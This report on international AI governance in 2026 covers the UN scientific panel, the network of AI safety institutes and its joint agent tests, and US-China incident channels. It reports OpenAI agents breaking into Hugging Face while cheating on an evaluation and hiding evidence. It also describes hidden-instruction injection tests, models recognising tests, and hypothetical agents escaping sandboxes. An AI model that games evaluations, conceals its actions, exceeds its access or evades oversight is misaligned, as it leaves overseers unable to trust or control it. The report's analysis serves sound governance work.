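The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel by consensus in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, along with the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two American scientists still serve on the panel, because members sit in a personal capacity. The members come from 37 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Israel and eight African states. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

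The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks, in reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The resolution excludes military AI. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), UN officials support its work, but its findings do not need UN approval.

The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. The experts completed it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The UN (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary findings as a broad consensus and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Some of the ranges in the report are very wide. For example, forecasts of AI's economic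 effect run from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation.

The panel followed with a shorter brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face had disclosed about two months earlier. The panel could not have responded as quickly with an annual report.

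### Where the two lists differ

The UN panel arranges its findings by the part of life that AI affects, such as the economy, security, or human rights and democracy.

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Security |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Mainly a gap in the evidence; military uses fall outside the mandate |
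| Loss of control | Malfunction | Security, as a failure of alignment |
| Jobs | Systemic risk | Economy |
| Dependence on AI companions | Systemic risk, under human autonomy | Individual flourishing and child safety |
| Environment | No longer covered | Security, systems and environment |
| The AI divide | No section of its own | A main finding |

The Safety Report and the UN panel can therefore classify the same failure differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In the Safety Report's scheme, this would count as a malfunction. The UN panel discusses it under culture and language, as one result of AI serving most languages poorly. Both descriptions are right, but they call for different remedies. Engineers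 can make one translation system more reliable, but ending the neglect of a language also depends on who pays for data and research.

The word "systemic" causes more confusion. The Safety Report notes in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas the report uses it for the effects of widespread use. The report covers most of the dangers that the EU's code of practice calls systemic, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but classifies none of them as systemic. An EU official and a Safety Report contributor could therefore agree that "systemic risks" deserve priority but mean different risks.

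Experts can clear up some of this ambiguity. The Paris statement praised "open AI models" without specifying what had to be open. The UN panel distinguishes between proprietary models, open-weight models, open-source models that come with some of the components needed to reproduce them, and fully open development. It rates developers' ability to limit misuse of proprietary models as "maximum but currently insufficient", and finds that they have almost no such ability in the other three cases. Governments that disagree about open release could adopt these terms without giving up their positions.

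### Loss of control in five texts

Governments and experts have each tried to describe the danger of losing control of AI.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | A model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" |
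| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | One of several dangers that arise where AI behaviour "diverges from human goals and values" |
| UN brief, September 2026 | Humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" |

The Safety Report and the UN brief give the clearest definitions of loss of control, but they describe different degrees of failure. The Safety Report's definition applies only when people have lost control and have no clear way to recover it, while the brief's also applies when they can't exercise control reliably.

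The Hugging Face incident does not fit the Safety Report's definition, but it might fit the brief's. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it found out what they had done, so there was a path to regaining control. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dates the agents' activity to between May and July and notes that no human directed the individual steps. An official could reasonably say that OpenAI lacked reliable control in those weeks. The panel is more cautious, calling the incident a warning about one possible route to loss of control.

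Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's conclusion that the agents pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. That conclusion helped to settle whether the agents had merely done their assigned work in the wrong place. The panel also found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so its account of the events is limited to what those sources covered.

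The brief also separates two kinds of failure that the Safety Report groups together as malfunctions. A system may make a mistake because it lacks knowledge or skill, and making it more competent often helps. But if a capable system is pursuing the wrong goal, more competence can make matters worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The panel therefore gives good reason to doubt that a better model will fix loss of control, as a minister might expect if they thought of it as a kind of unreliability.

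The two bodies' conclusions sound different but are compatible. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, used research from before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defined strictly. After the summer's incident, Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The UN panel's brief does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but the panel does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

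Neither definition sets a threshold, and "reliably" has the same weakness as the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully". If a company has to stop its agents 5,000 times a year and the stop command works 99.9% of the time, the command will fail about five times a year. Experts can tell a government how to check a claim of 99.9% reliability. If testers run 3,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Experts can also warn that this assumes agents behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful because, as both bodies report, models increasingly recognise tests.

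Science can't determine whether five failures a year are too many, because the answer depends on what the agents can reach when the command fails, who would suffer, and what people gain from using the agents. A government might accept five failures among agents that tidy spreadsheets but none among agents with access to a power grid. Another government, with more to gain from automation, might set different limits based on the same evidence.

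### Who has used the classifications

Neither classification appears to have become part of a law or a summit declaration. California came closest in June 2025, when experts advising the governor sorted AI risks into malicious, malfunction and systemic risks, much as the Safety Report does. But SB 53, which the governor signed that September, uses only one category, "catastrophic risk".

The EU code's list of four risks resembles part of the Safety Report's, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code. The resemblance may therefore reflect the same people's judgement more than the report's influence. The AI Act's definition probably came from neither body, since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, before even the interim report was published.

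The New Delhi summit offers the clearest evidence that governments did not use the Safety Report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced the companies' commitments there, wrote a foreword to the report that highlighted "dangerous capability thresholds" and noted that frameworks for managing risk had few quantitative benchmarks. On 20 February, a panel that included Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the report at the summit, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The declaration, released a day later, neither sets such a threshold nor promises to work on one. At least 25 of the 29 countries that had nominated advisers to the report endorsed the declaration, so ignorance of the evidence probably does not explain the omission.

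Scientists have made more use of the Safety Report. The UN panel made its own categories but cites the report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers may act too late if they wait for good evidence and choose badly if they don't. A UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on AI deception lists the 2025 edition as a resource. Researchers at a meeting that Singapore organised in 2025 also built on that edition, but they sorted their research priorities into their own categories of development, assessment and control. They met again in May 2026 and updated the priorities in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

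The experts' terms for AI risks have spread further than their risk categories. On 23 September 2026, two days after the UN brief appeared, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including possible loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France convened the meeting and that Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The timing is weak evidence that the brief had any influence, because governments had been discussing control since Bletchley, and several other incidents had alarmed them that summer.

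### Whose expertise, and how independent

Almost all the institutions listed for the Safety Report's writers are in North America or Europe, and about 85% of UN members nominated no adviser. Experts nominated by Rwanda, Indonesia and Chile did comment on the draft, as did groups such as the African Centre for Technology Studies, but this is a smaller role than writing it.

The UN panel is less open to this objection because its members come from all five UN regional groups, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes. Nationality is an imperfect measure, since the Senegalese member, Adji Bousso Dieng, works at Princeton. A harder problem is that, as the panel acknowledges, evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. A member from Uganda can point out that nobody has studied a question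 in Kampala, but can't supply the missing results.

The complaint that the two efforts duplicate each other is also fair. Bengio leads both, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Officially, the Safety Report covers frontier AI and the panel covers all of AI. That division lasted less than a year before the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, one of the Safety Report's main subjects. When the two reports agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because they share leadership and the panel cites the Safety Report.

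There is still a case for keeping both the Safety Report and the UN panel. The report examines a few dangers in detail, while the panel can respond to events. The panel also includes scientists from Russia and Iran, whose governments nominated no adviser to the report. If a dispute at the UN stopped the panel, the report could continue.

### Evidence without advice

The ban on recommendations attracts the opposite complaint, that experts describe a danger and then offer no advice when governments most need help. At the launch of the preliminary report, António Guterres said, "What we do with it is now up to all of us," according to UN News (2026). In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Ressa asked whether the UN's member states would act.

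The ban on policy recommendations is well justified. Governments with opposed policies can support a common account of the evidence because it does not commit them to a remedy. If either body had recommended licensing frontier models, some governments would probably have attacked the evidence to block the proposal. Experts also have no mandate to decide how much danger a population should accept.

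In practice, evidence and advice are hard to separate. The panel wrote in its preliminary report that quick international action on shared standards could reduce risk, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks among developers, governments and scientists. A government that distrusts the UN may notice that this conclusion came from a UN body. Readers also treat options as advice. The panel described its September brief as a review of possible approaches, but Digital Trends reported in *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* that the panel "wants" layered defences, including kill switches.

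Experts could also tell governments what each possible limit would mean in practice, without recommending one. If a stop command were allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, for example, they could state how many trials a company must run, in what conditions, and which current systems would pass. Neither body has published such a guide, which would require a test that laboratories in different countries carry out in the same way.

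## The network of AI safety institutes: testing the same models together

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU also endorsed an annex on the science of AI safety, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). It commits them to very little. They share an intent "to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding, and these steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together, but they set no deadline. They also announced an ambition to build an international network, which they launched six months later.

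### From San Francisco to Seoul

Institutes and offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya joined although it had not endorsed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had endorsed it but take part only through the EU. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm.

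In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and presented public trust in AI as the way to increase its adoption.

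Two months later the members published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose before they start and report how uncertain their results are. In July 2026 the network, still with the same ten members, met in Seoul and completed its first common guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

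### The joint exercises

| Exercise | Lead institutes | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented answers and languages |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking) | AI agents that use tools to carry out tasks |
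| Two-country test, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work |

Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined the second exercise, and Australia contributed, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same nine members took part in the third. The United States is not listed for either exercise, although the third used some of its test code.

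The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that members presented the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver. Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

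The agents did poorly, with Model A passing between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, had reached about 99%, though the models and subjects were different. The pass rates in the third exercise also don't measure only safety, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that kind of failure.

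To test hacking ability, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly released models on 79 puzzles from one collection and 40 professional-level puzzles from another, ten times each. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles from the first collection and 10.5% of those from the second, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letter, so nobody can use these results to restrict a particular product. They wanted to learn how to test agents, and the exercise was more informative about that than the pass rates suggest.

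The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up one of its findings, that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. They traced such failures to agents misjudging who will see the data or how private it is.

### Why one model gets two scores

A minor test setting can affect one model's score much more than another's. Temperature, for example, controls how random a model's output is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the first collection of puzzles fell by 39%, while Model F's changed little. (The list of key findings in the published account swaps the two models.) New prompts lowered both models' scores by a few points, but the institutes' statistical analysis found no significant effect from prompts overall.

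When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually found another way to run them and their scores dropped only slightly. But on the first collection, Model E used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and Model F used 120 times as many. An institute with a small computing budget might have cut off those attempts and recorded them as failures.

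Some attempts failed mainly because of problems with the tests. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

Scoring rules can produce larger differences than any of this. About half of the 79 puzzles were solved by a model on some attempts but not others. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 30% of the time. An institute that averages the attempts will report about 30%, but one that counts the puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds has a 97% chance of counting it. Averaging suits a company that wants a reliable assistant, while counting any success suits a government worried about a criminal who can keep trying.

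The institutes used two AI models to judge the answers and had people check the judgements. One judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In some cases an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the task, while some AI judges passed it. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

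Institutes can report different overall pass rates for the same model. The Canadian institute gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, or 89 of 156 tasks, while the French institute gives it as 60%. Excluding eight tasks as impossible to assess could explain the difference, since it would raise the Canadian figure to about 60%.

Translation also causes problems. Sometimes a tool failed because a name had been translated in the task but was still in English in the tool. Singapore's institute, which handled the Hindi version, replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic for an Indian user but also changed it slightly.

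A model that scores higher in another language may not be safer in it. When a file contained a hidden instruction, both agents did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe there as they became more capable. Overall, Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If those were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 21 points, so a single run can't establish that the model is safer in English.

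NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) addresses many of these problems. It recommends that testers comparing models always score them by the same criteria. Using the same prompts and settings isn't always the fairest comparison, though, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The guidance also recommends recording which company hosts the model, since hosts can run versions of the same model that differ greatly in ability.

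### Agreement on the measure, not on the limit

Members have different reasons for doing this work. Britain emphasises trust and adoption. The EU's code of practice requires developers to run evaluations that others can reproduce, so the EU's AI Office has a legal use for common methods. American officials want their participation to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. This resembles Sunstein's description of people who agree on what to do but disagree about why.

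The institutes can agree on the guidance because it doesn't require any government to accept a limit. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so each government can decide what to do about a score.

The separation isn't perfect, because choosing between an average score and the best of ten attempts involves a view about whom to worry about. Members have also left open whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, two institutes can reproduce each other's scores exactly and still not know whether those scores are evidence of danger.

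The network has done more for the test than for the other four parts of a full definition. Its third exercise also produced usable descriptions by specifying what counted as a pass or a failure in each situation. But those descriptions cover fraud, leaks and hacking, not the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul. The guidance leaves out studies of how much a model helps people, which are needed to assess the weapons risk, and tests of propensity, which are needed to assess evasion of oversight. It also leaves out tests of agents and attempts to defeat safeguards. NAAIMES may cover these in later publications, and members have said that agents will get particular attention next.

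Secrecy will make tests for weapons risks harder to share. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material on chemical, biological and cyber dangers, because publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. This is sensible, but governments could then share a common test for the most serious risks only with other governments they trust.

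The network has not set a threshold or imposed a duty. France's institute came closest to raising the issue when it advised testers with limited resources to decide first which results would change the next step. A government that followed this advice would have to write down a threshold, at least for itself.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name reflected a change in focus, because the institute would no longer focus on bias and freedom of speech. Spanish has one word for both "safety" and "security", so Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'* gave the old and new names as the same. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with instructions to work on security and help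 industry write voluntary standards. In 2026 the US government also removed "safety" from the name of the institute's industry consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

These changes have harmed work on frontier risk less than the names suggest. Both institutes still test models for hacking ability, and one of the consortium's six new groups covers chemical and biological security. The loss is greater for governments that care most about discrimination. The new name may also have helped keep the United States in the network, since its officials firmly rejected global governance elsewhere, but no member has said so.

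A greater worry is that members may keep their results secret, which would prevent other institutes from comparing scores with them. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was either partial or short, because CAISI's findings on Chinese open-weight models have since appeared, including those from a joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain.

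### Access that a government can withdraw

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but testing a closed model before its release requires the developer's consent. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements the two companies signed with the US institute in August 2024 were not legally binding.

Such arrangements proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month without giving Britain's institute access, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had it. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models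 from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies", a remark repeated in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Washington reversed the policy in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that Britain would test the next models but declined to promise that the access would last. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he says that anyone relying on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

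Britain coordinates the network, has the best-funded AI safety institute and is a close American ally. If Britain can lose access for a few weeks, Kenya has little reason to expect any access at all. Members could still share a testing method and use it on whatever models they can get, but a common test of the most dangerous current model depends on a few American companies and on the White House.

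### Who is outside

Kenya is the network's only African member and its only developing country, unless Singapore's diplomatic classification qualifies it as one. It wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking results. The exercise also included Kiswahili, a language in which the AI judges proved especially unreliable. A government that relied on an English test would have missed this problem.

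India hosted a summit where the network met, but it is not a member. No Latin American country is a member either. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu, but Singapore's institute analysed the Hindi results. The exercise also included Farsi and Mandarin, although Iran and China did not take part. Testing models in a country's language is useful to its people, but it gives their government no say in what counts as a failure.

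Neither the network's members nor Beijing seems to have publicly explained China's absence. China did not take part in the leaders' session that produced the Statement of Intent, and the American aim of countering "authoritarian influence" now makes an invitation to the network unlikely. The members can test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, but they have no agreed way to compare results with Chinese testers or to examine a Chinese model before its release.

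Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, regards the network as one of the most tangible results of the summits. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she proposes linking the institutes' work with the UN's scientific panel, so that more of the world helps decide what to measure and how. Chinese, Indian and Latin American scientists could then comment on a test without their governments joining the network. But the United States voted against the panel's appointment and would probably resist giving it a role in American testing.

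## The United States and China, 2026: agreeing what counts as an AI incident

China is not a member of the network of institutes that test AI models together, so the United States and China, which together have most of the world's frontier developers, have no joint body to examine a dangerous model. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to something more modest, a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. By late November the two governments had not said publicly what would count as an incident. An incident should be easier to define than a risk, because it has already happened and officials only have to decide whether it is serious enough to report.

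### Two names for one arrangement

The White House announced the arrangement on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
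| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Incidents that require a report | Not specified | Not specified |

According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. The Chinese list of outcomes, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "AI". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had accepted the new name. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China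 AI hotline?*.

The difference between "superintelligence" and "AI incidents" may be only a matter of labels, since Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. But researchers have long used the word for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to those might cover few systems or none. "AI incidents" could include a driverless bus that hits a cyclist in Wuhan. If the two governments ever relied on these terms to decide whether to send a warning, they would be using different criteria.

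The September announcement left other gaps. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) noted that the White House had not named the agencies that would run the channel or the kinds of incident it would be used for. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) added that there was no opening date and no account of what information each side would share.

Officials had been more specific before the summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from both countries discussed early warnings of potential threats at talks in New York. Arab48 reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave two examples of the risks discussed: AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways, and cyberattacks by non-state actors. In both cases, the victim might blame the other government for an attack that neither government had ordered. This would have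 been a usable first description of an incident, and it's unclear why neither announcement included it.

The leaders also described the purpose differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both. Xi also asked the two countries to prevent misuse together and to stop putting up barriers against each other, according to Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026). He probably meant American controls on the sale of advanced chips.

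### What the November talks settled

Nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent suggested that the dialogue was about to become more technical. He told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a way for them to alert each other to "serious incidents" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The word "serious", which was missing from the September wording, sets a threshold of sorts, but Bessent did not say how serious an incident would have to be.

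Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays a later NBC interview in which Trump said they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for super intelligence, and added that "we didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account was no more specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The White House had not issued its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

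On 20 November Bessent announced something more definite, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. If he is right, the agreement covers a subject that the summit declarations left out. It would also extend a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

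However, the scope of the military promise is unclear even from Bessent's own words. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then chose the targets without human input, that would satisfy the last version of the promise but break the first.

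The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting include no definition of an incident, no named contact and no opening date for the channel. Officials may have settled these things privately, which would be normal for a crisis channel, but Trump's remark about definitions suggests that at least the leaders had not settled them.

The meeting came at a poor time for the two countries to share secrets. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's use of advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

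### What a usable trigger needs

A government can share only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither country has quite this kind of system. California gives developers 15 days to report in most cases and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the reports go to US authorities, and there is no channel for sharing them with China. There appears to be no general federal reporting requirement, and Trump opposes strong regulation. China has had stricter rules on cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, which give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report. But those rules were written for network failures and attacks, so a Chinese developer might not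 have to report that its model deceived its testers.

A legal duty also can't give a company knowledge it lacks. OpenAI took days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both governments have encouraged the release of open-weight models, whose developers may never learn what people do with the copies.

The two governments then need to agree on how severe an event must be to count as an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed had different events in mind. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. The table applies both ideas to invented events.

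| Event | Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent enters a Chinese university's server, copies some files and damages nothing | Report | No report |
| During a test, an agent shuts down a hospital in the other country | Report | Report |
| Criminals direct a model step by step and steal $2 billion from a bank | Probably no report, because people directed the model | Report |
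| A Chinese company's agent escapes from its test environment but never leaves the company's network | No report | No report |

The last event might be the most useful warning of the four, because the next model to escape could be harder to stop. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would probably count it as an incident, since one of her two categories is accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. (The other is deliberate attacks using AI.) It is also the event a government would least like to reveal, because it involves an unreleased model and no foreign victim who might find out without being told.

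Setting the level too low would produce too many false alarms. Suppose companies in the two countries record 1,000 unexpected actions by agents in a year, and 2 of them endanger the other country. If officials forward both of those and, out of caution, 5% of the harmless ones, they will send about 52 warnings. About 50 of those will be false alarms, and the officials receiving them may stop reading carefully before the second real warning arrives.

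The channel also needs people to answer it. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions, while Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel probably needs both levels, since technical staff would be no use in a nuclear crisis and a line between leaders' offices would be no use for most incidents involving AI agents. Calls may still go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so it is unclear which channel the countries should use when nobody yet knows whether an AI-driven attack is military.

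Protecting sensitive information is the hardest part, and Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides do it. If an agent has broken into a hospital through an unknown software flaw, a warning to China that identifies the flaw would let it repair its own hospitals, but would also give its hackers a way into American ones. Leaving out the flaw would make the warning safer to send but much less useful. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and in 2022 Microsoft warned that the state might be stockpiling them as weapons. American officials would presumably consider that when deciding how much to disclose.

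The United States and China could agree on a short first message that gives only the time, the kind of system affected, whether the agent is still active and whether the sender believes the incident was an accident. That would be enough to prevent the worst misunderstanding, in which one country retaliates for something the other didn't intend. They could then decide case by case whether to help each other with repairs.

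### Graded responses or red lines

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that countries develop a common set of risk terms and use graduated responses to dangers instead of fixed red lines. His proposal is not necessarily official policy, but it suits the incident channel well because officials could begin with small cases and define catastrophe later.

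An invented scale shows how such a scheme might work for incidents.

| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent ignores a limit during a test and its developer stops it | Record the incident at home |
| 2 | An agent escapes from its test environment but harms nobody outside | Describe it, without secrets, at the next dialogue |
| 3 | An agent breaks into a computer in the other country | Warn the other government within 24 hours |
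| 4 | An agent disrupts a power grid or comes close to a nuclear command system | Call the other leader's office at once |

The scale would make false alarms less of a problem, since most of the 52 warnings could wait for a meeting. The two governments could also use it even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

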